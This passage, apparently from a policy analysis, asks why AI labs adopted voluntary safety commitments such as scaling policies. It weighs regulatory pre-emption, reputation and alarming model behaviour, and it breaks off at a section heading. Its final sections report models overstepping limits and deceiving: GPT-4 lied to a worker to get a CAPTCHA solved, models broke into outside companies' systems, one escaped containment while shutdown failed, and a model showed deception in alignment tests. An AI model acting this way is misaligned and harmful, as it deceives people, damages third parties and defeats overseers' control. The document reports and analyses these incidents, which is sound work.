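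Maxwell and colleagues found support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases when growing membership in conservation groups made regulation more likely. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the other half of the theory in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict environmental rules, especially when every company in an industry joined. If people react to AI in the same way, the White House and Seoul commitments were much better suited to heading off a law than Anthropic's first scaling policy, which covered one company.

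If the labs made their promises to head off laws, we would expect them to have made them when a law looked likely, opposed laws that would enforce the same promises, and scaled the promises back once a law looked unlikely.

### Promises out of step with threats

| Company | First scaling policy | Legal threats at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | The White House was preparing an executive order; Congress was unlikely to act |
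| OpenAI | December 2023 | European negotiators had agreed on the AI Act earlier that month |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | California was debating SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest models |
| Meta | February 2025 | California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, and President Trump had revoked the executive order; European officials were still drafting a code of practice |

Google DeepMind's timing fits the theory best, but the company published its policy four days before the Seoul announcement, which explains the date better. Meta's timing fits worst. In August 2024, when SB 1047 was close to passing, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that several leading developers had policies like those the bill required, naming itself, Google and OpenAI, and complained that some other companies still had none. Meta was one of the companies without a policy. Publishing one would have helped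 it argue that the bill was unnecessary, but it didn't do so until just over four months after Newsom vetoed the bill. Amazon and Microsoft also waited until after the veto to publish theirs.

Pre-emption is a more plausible motive for the White House commitments, because seven large companies made them together while the administration was preparing an executive order, and signing gave the companies some influence over it. But they agreed that the commitments would last only until regulations covered much the same issues. A company hoping to prevent regulation is unlikely to have asked for that clause, although officials may have insisted on it.

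### The fight over SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt a safety policy, undergo audits and be able to shut a model down. A developer's liability for harm would also have depended on the quality of its policy.

The bill's opponents used the voluntary commitments against it. In March 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) wrote on behalf of eight trade groups that the bill was "more far-reaching than anything seen to date in voluntary commitments". By August it was urging legislators, in its *Floor Alert* (2024), to vote no and support a national approach instead, "which is why many of our members have signed on" to the White House commitments.

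That sentence shows that the industry used the promises to oppose a law, but it is only weak evidence that companies made them for that purpose. Taken literally, it does admit that motive, but lobbyists wrote it 13 months after the first companies signed, when they needed an argument against a bill that had not existed in July 2023.

On 21 August, OpenAI made a similar argument in a letter opposing the bill. OpenAI (2024) listed the White House commitments among the federal efforts already under way, and said that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. It also supported three bills in Congress, none of which would have required a company to adopt a safety policy. As OpenAI described them, one backed a federal safety institute, another gave researchers access to computing and data, and the third paid for AI education.

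The letter did not mention the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI had written the framework to head off legislation, the letter would probably have cited it, because the bill would have required a very similar document.

Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Google warned that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news site. A Meta executive objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" (*Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Washington Examiner).

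Anthropic first offered support if legislators amended the bill. On the day OpenAI sent its letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the amended version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He listed compulsory safety policies first among those benefits, since nothing then stopped a company from misleading the public about its policy or test results. Anthropic had objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It also disliked parts of the bill close to its own stated values, such as whistleblower protections that it thought people could abuse.

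Senator Scott Wiener replied to OpenAI that the bill asked large labs to do "what they've already committed to doing", according to *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*. He used the same promises to defend the bill that the lobbyists used to oppose it. After Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, Wiener's office said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

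### A fairer test

A company could sincerely support its own promises and still dislike SB 1047, because the bill added audits and liability. That defence would be much weaker for a company opposing SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's next bill. His office said that it "codifies these voluntary commitments", naming Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The bill requires large developers to have a safety framework and report serious incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded that the state senate had passed it by 37 votes to none.

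Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. It argued that the bill would formalise what it and many other labs already did, and that without the bill they might face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programmes to compete. A company that wanted its promise to replace a law would not have argued that safety programmes might weaken without one.

OpenAI's response looks much more like pre-emption. On 11 August 2025, its head of global affairs asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had already agreed to federal testing and said it would sign the code. The request is the clearest written attempt by a leading lab to replace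 a state requirement with a voluntary promise, but it is weak evidence of why OpenAI had published its framework 20 months earlier.

Silicon Valley as a whole fought SB 53 less hard than its predecessor. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* reported that it no longer seemed to be "at war" with Wiener, presumably because the bill required much less.

The companies divided differently over the European code. Signing it was one way to show compliance with the European Union's AI Act, which was already law. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, although Google complained that European rules could slow AI down. Meta refused, but the act still applied to it, so its refusal shows that it disliked the code's terms, not that it had hoped to prevent the law.

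New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators won back some of what she had removed. She signed it on 19 December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to largely match California's wording. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support. By then they had to comply with California's law, so a second, similar law would have added little to their costs.

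Other parts of the industry kept fighting. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) describes a campaign by technology companies and universities that spent perhaps $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against the act and may have reached more than two million people. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, planned to oppose one of the act's two sponsors in an election. Brockman's political giving, though not company policy, makes OpenAI's support for the law less convincing.

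### When the executive order disappeared

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to share safety-test results with the government. If companies had been keeping their scaling policies because they feared federal rules, they should then have started to drop the policies, or at least stopped writing new ones.

The number of companies with a scaling policy rose from five to at least 11 by the end of February, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all kept theirs. Williams and Freund report that 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted one by March 2026.

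This is good evidence that the policies did not depend on a federal threat, but it is not conclusive. The order had never required a scaling policy. The Seoul deadline was three weeks away when Trump took office, so the companies facing it had probably already written most of their texts. The legal threat had also shifted to Europe, which was drafting its code, and to the states, which had more reason to act without federal rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

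In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, citing a political climate hostile to regulation. A company that had made such a promise to head off a law would have reason to drop it once a law looked unlikely, but so would a company that had made it in the hope of a law binding every lab.

SB 53, which came into force on 1 January 2026, may have given companies another reason to be careful about what they promised, because a developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework. But the law probably mattered little to Anthropic's decision. Holden Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change seven months before Newsom signed the bill, and Anthropic had put its legal duties in a separate compliance document.

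### The designers wanted a law

The people who invented scaling policies had the opposite aim from the lobbyists. Karnofsky hoped voluntary safeguards would become a minimum for regulation if politicians wanted to act, and thought they might be the best anyone could get if politicians did not. METR described the policies as practice for later rules. It expected companies' experience, and the people who had gained it, to help governments write better rules. It also thought outsiders would probably want higher standards than companies set for themselves.

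Much of this has happened. Williams and Freund say that the companies' frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules. Anthropic now publishes a framework because California requires one. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to reports quoted by Skadden.

A voluntary policy could help both opponents and supporters of a law, so executives who approve one to stop a law may help bring it about. The policy raises v, so a law has less to add. But it can also lower K, the cost of campaigning for the law, because campaigners can point to a rule that companies already follow and opponents find it harder to call the rule impossible. In the earlier example, safeguards worth 41 stopped a campaign that cost 60. If those safeguards also cut the cost of the campaign to 50, the public would again gain from pressing for the law, which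 would still add 59.

In California, the second effect seems to have been stronger by 2025. Meta's complaint that no standards existed became much less persuasive once a dozen companies, including Meta, had published frameworks. A researcher who wanted regulation and an executive who did not could both have approved such a framework, because they only had to agree that the company should publish it.

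Pre-emption also includes softening a law, and the companies had more success with that. SB 53 requires a company to write thresholds but lets it choose them. Anthropic had recommended in its 2024 letter that rules "require a safety process without prescribing what is in it", at least until the field matured. If no company had published a policy, California might have prescribed particular tests or passed nothing. But the amended SB 1047 had already left the details to companies. SB 53's biggest concessions relative to SB 1047 concerned audits and liability, and the veto of SB 1047 explains them better than the existence of scaling policies does.

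### Telling the motives apart

A company can support a law without meaning well. On 21 August 2026, after its models had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it was the first major lab to request changes to the law, which it had not supported until Newsom signed it. On 9 September, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent risk assessments, Nair reported.

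OpenAI's request for more regulation is hard to describe as pre-emption, but a company can also use a law against its competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI-control company and thought the proposal could protect OpenAI with a regulatory "moat". OpenAI had already paid for much of the monitoring it wanted the state to require. A year earlier, it had warned Newsom that young companies often couldn't absorb such costs as large firms could. Kimura added that the safeguards might still be necessary.

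The same suspicion applies to Anthropic, which had one of the strictest safety policies when it supported making such policies compulsory. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company was on the defensive that October over a bill it had drafted. A lab might draft a bill because it wants regulation or because it wants to choose the terms.

A company's support for a law would be more convincing if the law hurt it more than its rivals. Its position on federal law is also informative. Companies that opposed SB 1047 said they objected to a patchwork of state rules, so they should accept a national law as strict as California's. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), two House members proposed in June 2026 to suspend state AI laws for three years, and a safety group said their plan did too little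 about advanced AI. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, names Google among the companies lobbying Congress to override state rules. If such a company also resisted strict federal requirements, its objection to a patchwork would look like an excuse.

The best evidence would be private documents from before each promise, particularly lobbying plans. A memo from the autumn of 2023 proposing to show legislators the Preparedness Framework would strongly suggest that OpenAI wrote it partly to head off laws. No such memo is public. The public record does show companies and their lobbyists using promises to argue against bills that appeared later, but that is much more common than making a promise for that purpose.

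## How much did reputation count?

A safety promise can benefit a company even if no legislator notices it. The public may trust the company's products more. Business customers may feel safer connecting its models to their own systems, and investors may worry less about lawsuits and scandals. Insurers may charge a careful company less, and officials may listen to it when they write rules or award contracts. These audiences don't all want the same thing, so a refusal that impresses the public can lose the company a customer.

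In other industries, companies have promised to behave better when outsiders distrusted them. Jennifer Nash explains in a National Academies chapter that trade associations adopted environmental codes where citizens and government thought an industry lacked self-control, could not be trusted or was inherently unsafe. Many people thought this about AI in 2023. Holden Karnofsky had the impression that year that AI companies were keen to look responsible. This fits the pattern, though we can't tell from it whose opinion they cared about.

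### Credit now, embarrassment later

A company gets credit for a promise as soon as it signs, but it suffers embarrassment only if it falls short and somebody finds out. Karnofsky was counting on that embarrassment when he helped design scaling policies.

Invented numbers can show how the two effects interact. Suppose a company gains 10 from signing, loses 6 by keeping the promise, and loses 20 if it is caught breaking it. If outsiders have a 50% chance of discovering a breach, the company would lose 10 on average by breaking the promise, so it keeps it and nets 4. If the chance is only 10%, it would lose 2 on average, so it breaks the promise and nets 8. The company signs in both cases but prefers the promise that is harder to check, as long as its audience gives equal credit for both.

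One test of how much reputation counted is to compare what companies did in public with what they did where outsiders could not check. Companies that wanted only the credit should have signed widely and then done least in private, while those that wanted the safeguards for their own sake should have done about as much in both settings.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies a related problem with a mathematical model of two developers in a race. Skipping precautions saves money and time but risks a disaster that wipes out the careless developer's gains. If careless work is 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, the developers tend to skip precautions, even though both would be better off if everyone took them.

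In the model, developers can also promise to be careful, refuse to promise, or promise and cheat. Promises made development safer when the other developer or an outside institution punished cheats by slowing them down. Developers who had promised nothing went unpunished. For the AI labs, embarrassment would have to serve as the punishment, and it slows a company down only if customers, recruits or officials act on the broken promise.

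### What sixteen companies could show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by the end of 2024. It used 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether a company had a programme to detect disloyal insiders. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

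The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had signed only in July 2024.

| Promise | Average score | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Largely, but companies that generated neither could still get full marks |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | Yes |
| Research harms to society | 55% | Partly; the promise is vague |
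| Share information about risks | 53% | Rarely; every company got one of the four points for joining a government consortium |
| Test models before release | 35% | Only if the company publishes details |
| Help with society's largest problems | 35% | Partly; the promise is vague |
| Encourage outsiders to report faults | 34% | Yes |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% or 23% | Hardly at all |

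The paper gives two averages for the promise to protect model weights because it scores Palantir zero in the text but gives it full marks in a table. This promise has the lowest average either way, and at least ten of the companies scored zero on it.

The companies signed in large numbers and scored worst on security, the promise that outsiders could least easily check. Companies that wanted only the credit would probably do the same, but the scores don't establish that motive, because the researchers measured disclosure. A company whose security is hidden from outsiders will score badly whether that security is excellent or terrible.

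Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The companies had promised to report on their models, but they had never agreed to publish other evidence of what they were doing, and publishing details of their security could help thieves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of companies with good security would publish enough to score a point, compared with 5% of those with bad security. If a company initially seemed 50% likely to have good security, a score of zero should lower that estimate to only about 42% (0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.95)). Companies also have a commercial reason to protect their models, and some signatories had few models of their own to protect.

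The reporting promise is a better test, because keeping it required a company to publish something. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations. Both are equally easy for outsiders to check, but a description of a model's abilities also helps to sell it. Some of the other 11 may have had an excuse, since the promise covered only models more powerful than earlier ones. Even so, the gap suggests that many signatories kept only the part of the promise that was good for business.

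The promise to encourage reports of faults doesn't fit the simple theory about reputation. A scheme that rewards people for reporting faults only works if they know about it, so a company that wanted credit had good reason to advertise one. Yet eight companies scored zero on this promise. Evidently, it made little difference that the promise was easy to check if few people were checking.

It is harder to argue that OpenAI and Anthropic only wanted the credit. They were the only two companies whose published tests covered every danger named in the commitments, and the only two with agreements giving a government institute access to their models. But the scores do not show whether signing changed what the companies did, because nobody scored them beforehand. OpenAI had already brought in outside experts to attack GPT-4 before it signed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged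 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better.

Several companies also claimed more than they could show. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited a bug bounty program but did not say that the program covered its AI. Both companies evidently saw value in appearing to comply.

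### The chemical industry's promises

Researchers can compare chemical companies' promises with their conduct, because US chemical plants must report their toxic releases whether or not their owners have promised anything. A company therefore cannot hide poor performance just by saying little about its voluntary programme.

The chemical industry's trade association started its Responsible Care programme in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies hurt careful companies too.

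All the association's members had to adopt the programme, which contained more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own pollution targets, much as each Seoul signatory later set its own thresholds. One board member called the enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment that no outsider had to verify, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

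*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies. It measured how well known each company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. Members tended to be larger and better known, and they polluted more than other companies in the same line of business. We would expect such companies to join if they cared about their reputation.

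In the main analysis, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during the period, so this second analysis could compare few companies both as members and as non-members. The results are good reason to doubt that membership helped, but much weaker evidence that it did harm.

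A dirty company might also have joined because it expected cleaning up to be difficult, in which case the programme would not have caused its slow progress. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* addresses this by using pressures on each company's other plants. If officials in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure does not directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana. Using such differences across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, the study found that members did no better on average. In some versions of the analysis, joining raised the toxicity of a plant's air pollution, relative to its size, by 7–9%. The average plant was reducing this by about 6% a year, so joining would have cancelled more than a year of progress.

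King and Lenox describe how such a programme can act as a "smoke screen". Outsiders can learn something from the different ways companies respond to public pressure, so the careless ones are harder to spot once every company makes the same promise. The White House commitments could have had the same effect, since Apple and OpenAI signed much the same text.

Outside auditors do not seem to have solved the problem. The association required independent certification from 2005, but *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. A similar body in the US nuclear industry apparently worked much better. King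 and Lenox think this was partly because a government regulator backed it, and once ordered a plant to shut down after the body shared its findings.

Embarrassment should work better on the leading AI labs than it did on chemical companies, because the labs are few and well known. But outsiders have no equivalent of the toxic-release figures to embarrass them with. The chemical programme may also have put pressure on companies that stayed out. Non-members cleaned up faster after 1990 than they had before, while members did not, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to non-members. Anthropic's complaint to California's governor about companies without a scaling policy could have drawn similar attention to those companies, but Meta still waited for the Seoul deadline.

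### Do grades change what companies do?

If companies care about their reputation, publishing grades should make them improve. So far there is little sign of this in AI.

In 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others scored companies' safety policies against the British government's recommendations for the Bletchley summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had no scaling policy at the time. They did not publish one for another 15 months, so any embarrassment the ranking caused was not enough to make them act quickly.

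Later graders had more material to assess. SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and Murray work, scored Anthropic's policy highest, but Anthropic still dropped its commitment to pause. The other leading American labs also weakened or dropped theirs despite the Future of Life Institute's reviews, though they might have gone further without public grading.

A company rewriting a clause soon after a grader criticised it would be better evidence of influence, especially if the company changed little else. Grades can also influence companies indirectly. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Kogen of a ranking that scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Kogen interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 campaign groups and read the ranking organisation's internal documents. Kogen found that the ranking gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information that they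 could use in different ways. If so, a company that ignores its score may still have to deal with campaigners who cite it.

Journalists can at least get companies to answer questions. On the first anniversary of the White House commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. But answering a journalist is much easier than changing how a company tests its models.

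### Do customers and investors pay for safety?

Reputation would be a strong motive if customers paid more for safer AI models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines when they would, using an economic model in which one AI company supplies several competing businesses. The model covers everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice, but not catastrophes.

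The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each business over the price of access. The businesses then decide how much to spend on further safety training and compete for customers. More training reduces the cost of accidents, but with diminishing returns. In Tsoy's formula, that cost is b/N^β, where N is the effective amount of safety training, b is how costly errors are, and β is how easily the model learns. If β is 0.5, a company needs four times as much training to halve the cost.

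Competition generally pushes the businesses that buy from an AI company to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. The AI company may spend too little, because it pays for the improvement while its customers keep part of the benefit. Suppose extra safety work would cost the company 10 and save three customers 5 each. The work is worth doing because it saves 15 in total, but if bargaining gives the company only half of that, it receives 7.5 and loses 2.5.

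The market rewards an AI company for some safety work, but not necessarily for enough of it, even when the harm falls on paying customers. The reward should be weaker still for preventing pandemics and model escapes, the dangers that scaling policies mainly address, because most of the victims would never have bought anything from the company.

Anthropic announced the RSP in 2023 with an assurance that Claude would remain available, which suggests that it did not expect the policy to win many customers. Some customers later asked for exemptions from Anthropic's protections against weapons-related requests.

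Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports on the company's 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Defense Department could lead customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using its technology, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September.

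The refusal concerned how customers use the models, so it is only indirect evidence about scaling policies, but it shows that a company can lose business by keeping to its limits. Most other customers seem to have cared more about how well the models worked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, about 45% more than in the previous quarter. He considered that growth disappointing by the company's standards and attributed the slowdown mainly to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'.

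Investors have more reason to worry about safety, since one serious failure could wipe out much of a company's value. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called misbehaving models a real investment risk because they could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of business customers' trust. The analyst also called safety central to Anthropic's brand. A scandal over a broken promise might therefore hurt Anthropic more than it would hurt a company that had never claimed to be careful.

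The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic said that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company shared this concern. But companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the length of the section is poor evidence that investors demanded safety.

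Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's filing for investors played down both the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs to reduce it, because Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal business as possible. If Anthropic believed that investors would pay extra for costly precautions, it had good reason to emphasise them. Mowshowitz also concluded that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but five weeks later it unilaterally delayed its next training run by at least six weeks.

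Investors could do little to stop that delay, because the founders kept control through a special share. In other industries, insurers might have charged careless companies more. But Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Insurers that cannot cover the largest losses have little reason to reward a lab for preventing them.

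## Did alarming behaviour by the models cause promises?

A lab may also become more careful because of what it learns about its own models, whether or not customers, investors or officials are watching. Its testers may find that a model can give real help with a biological weapon, or a model may break into a computer without permission. If such a discovery caused a promise, the discovery should have come before the promise, and the promise should address that danger.

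### What the labs had seen by 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts tested it for dangerous abilities and behaviour. In one test by the researchers who later became METR, the model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker it contacted asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight. OpenAI published an account of this when it released the model. But the researchers' overall finding was reassuring, since GPT-4 did not manage to copy itself.

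The White House commitments and the first three scaling policies still covered self-copying. The choice of what to test for therefore seems to have influenced those promises more than the results did. The tests also don't explain OpenAI's timing well. Its Preparedness Framework came nine months after GPT-4's release, and OpenAI had presented the plan for it as progress on the White House commitments.

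Anthropic's biological tests are better evidence. During the first half of 2023, its staff spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who found that its models sometimes gave expert-level information, though in most areas they did not do so often. In late July, Amodei warned a US Senate committee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out a biological attack. Eight weeks later Anthropic published the RSP, in which catastrophic misuse was one of the two triggers for level 3.

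The timing and subject both fit the idea that alarming behaviour led to the promise. But Anthropic released Claude 2 that same July, so it was more worried about later models than the one it had, which helps explain why it promised what it would do if a future model became dangerous. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for similar dangers earlier but published its policy later, so test results alone were evidently not enough to produce a policy quickly.

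### Why Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic did not apply its level 3 safeguards to any model for 20 months. In February 2025, it had to consider whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was too dangerous to release under the existing safeguards. It was days from releasing the model and closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. It decided that the model was not too dangerous, but warned that the next one might well need level 3 safeguards.

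Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. It had ruled out that any earlier model was over the threshold for these safeguards, but said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model was over it. In a trial, people tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small and the margins of error wide, so it remained uncertain how much the model would help a real attacker.

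Under the RSP, the company had to apply the stronger safeguards unless it had evidence that a model was safe under the weaker ones. It added filters that screened conversations for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

Anthropic released a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day and left it at level 2. In the weapons trial, people using Sonnet 4 had scored 42%. Anthropic had the same managers, rivals and political climate when it released both models, so these can't explain why only one got the stronger safeguards, but the test results can. This is some of the clearest evidence that a finding about a model changed what a lab did, although Anthropic ran and judged the tests itself and had a commercial reason to keep the stronger safeguards off its cheaper, more widely used model.

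The finding determined when Anthropic carried out an existing promise rather than creating a new one. The RSP had already set out roughly what Anthropic would do. OpenAI reasoned similarly. It applied its High safeguards for biological risk to an agent in July 2025 without definite proof that they were necessary, and by December it was planning as though new models could pose a High cybersecurity risk, as Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg.

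Unclear test results could also make a company less strict. In February 2026, they were one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its commitment to pause. By then, it had become much harder to treat a model as dangerous whenever its test results were unclear, because the next safeguards were so much harder to build.

### The break-ins of 2026

By June 2026 Amodei considered the evidence of risk "undeniable". His main example in *Policy on the AI Exponential* was Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability had led Anthropic to restrict access to it that spring. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, but according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them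 to attack Hugging Face.

Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of earlier tests. It mentioned OpenAI's disclosure and urged other labs to look too, so that disclosure may well have prompted the search. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

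In the January case, one of Anthropic's models broke into outside systems before the company dropped its commitment to pause in February. Anthropic did not find out about the break-in until about six months after that decision, so alarm over it could not have affected the decision.

Anthropic also changed its mind about what had gone wrong. All four tests were connected to the internet by mistake, though the models' instructions said they were not. In July Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models explained away evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic re-created the worst case, the model responsible took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials. Two newer models behaved similarly in about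 30%.

This affected what Anthropic promised, because a company that blames the model, and not just a faulty connection, has to change how it trains and tests models as well as fix the connection.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Did the company tie it to an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses parts of Astra's development | Yes, and also to Astra's growing hacking ability |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes tighter monitoring and test environments | Yes |
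| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cyberattacks | No, to test results |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Yes, to one that day |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No, to poor results in alignment tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay | No; Amodei denies a link |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes common limits on AI | No; it presents them as a way to keep humans in control |

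### What made OpenAI stop

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold as separate reasons for the steps the company announced in August. Either reason alone might have been enough to prompt those steps. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

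That promise applies once a model reaches the threshold, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached it until 1 September. The framework therefore did not yet require a pause in early August, which makes it more likely that the break-in brought the pause forward. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also presents the pause as a response to the escape. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that OpenAI was tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems. Those are the controls a lab would fix after an escape, though the rating on 1 September would have required stronger safeguards anyway.

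The September pause is easier to explain. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September, and OpenAI's means of shutting it down failed. The pause began the same day, a Sunday. A government deadline or planned announcement is very unlikely to have fallen on that date by chance.

OpenAI's response also matched what had gone wrong. The model had gained limited internet access, and OpenAI reported in November that frontier training now ran without any live access. A central system could now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Eight days after the escape, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that included a section on investigating misbehaviour. In this case the incident explains why OpenAI acted, when it acted, and much of what it promised.

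OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because of test results, without any known break-in by the model. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, and that The Wall Street Journal's sources described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Two pauses in two months had probably made managers less willing to overlook such results, and the company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

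Not every company whose models broke into other companies' systems stopped training. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had done so at three companies. Neither Meta nor Google publicly announced a halt like OpenAI's. Nor did Anthropic that summer, although its models had been involved in several cases. Anthropic responded to these cases, and to another reported by British government testers, with better monitoring and stricter rules for outside testing partners, as described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic said some of these precautions went further than the incidents strictly required.

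A break-in was therefore not enough by itself to make a lab stop training. OpenAI's managers may have been more frightened than those at the other labs, and OpenAI had a second escape within weeks of announcing its response to the first. It also had the evidence about Astra and a written rule about Critical models, while the other labs may have had nothing equivalent at the time.

### Why Anthropic delayed in November

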